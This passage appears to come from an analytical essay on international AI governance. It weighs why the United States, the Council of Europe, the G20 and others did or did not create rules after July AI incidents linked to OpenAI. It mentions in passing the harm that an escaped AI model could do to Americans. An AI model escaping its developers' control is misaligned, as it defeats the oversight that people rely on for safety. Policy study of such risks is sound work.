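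It is harder to explain why the United States did so little at home. If most of the harm from an escaped model would fall on Americans, their government should have enough reason to require safeguards. Defenders of this theory could reply that the damage was slight and strict rules looked expensive, which may be true. But nobody recorded how much harm Washington expected before it decided, so the reply can't be tested.

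The common-mode view fits the proposals most closely. The Nordic call and the Manchester Compact both include requests for incident reports and independent testing, which are useful to a government whether or not harm crosses its borders. The Grok episode also fits, since countries could and did restrict the product themselves. A weaker possible explanation is that governments ask for reporting and testing when they know they can't get anything stricter. The proposed UN institution goes further than the common-mode view would suggest, because its role includes verification, which matters mainly when states don't trust each other to keep their promises.

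Bargaining power and existing institutions explain the results best so far. The countries that wanted a new international body had little to offer the United States, which opposed one in a forum where it had great influence. The July incidents did not meet the conditions under which Wilkinson and colleagues expect a crisis to lead to lasting rules. The damage did not hurt the major powers equally, OpenAI published few details about the causes, and no international body had authority to step in. Because the incidents met none of these conditions, they can't show which ones matter, and four and a half months is a short time to judge any of these explanations.

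The Council of Europe's convention suggests that an existing institution can sometimes produce a treaty without a crisis. The Council already had a staff and a procedure for writing treaties, and had used them to write one on cybercrime. But none of the three views explains why the United States signed the convention in 2024 and by 2026 was urging the G20 to create no new AI institutions. American companies were leading developers at both times, and no AI disaster in between had made international rules less attractive. The president had changed, and Donald Trump's administration had dismantled much of its predecessor's AI policy because it saw that policy's safeguards as barriers to innovation.
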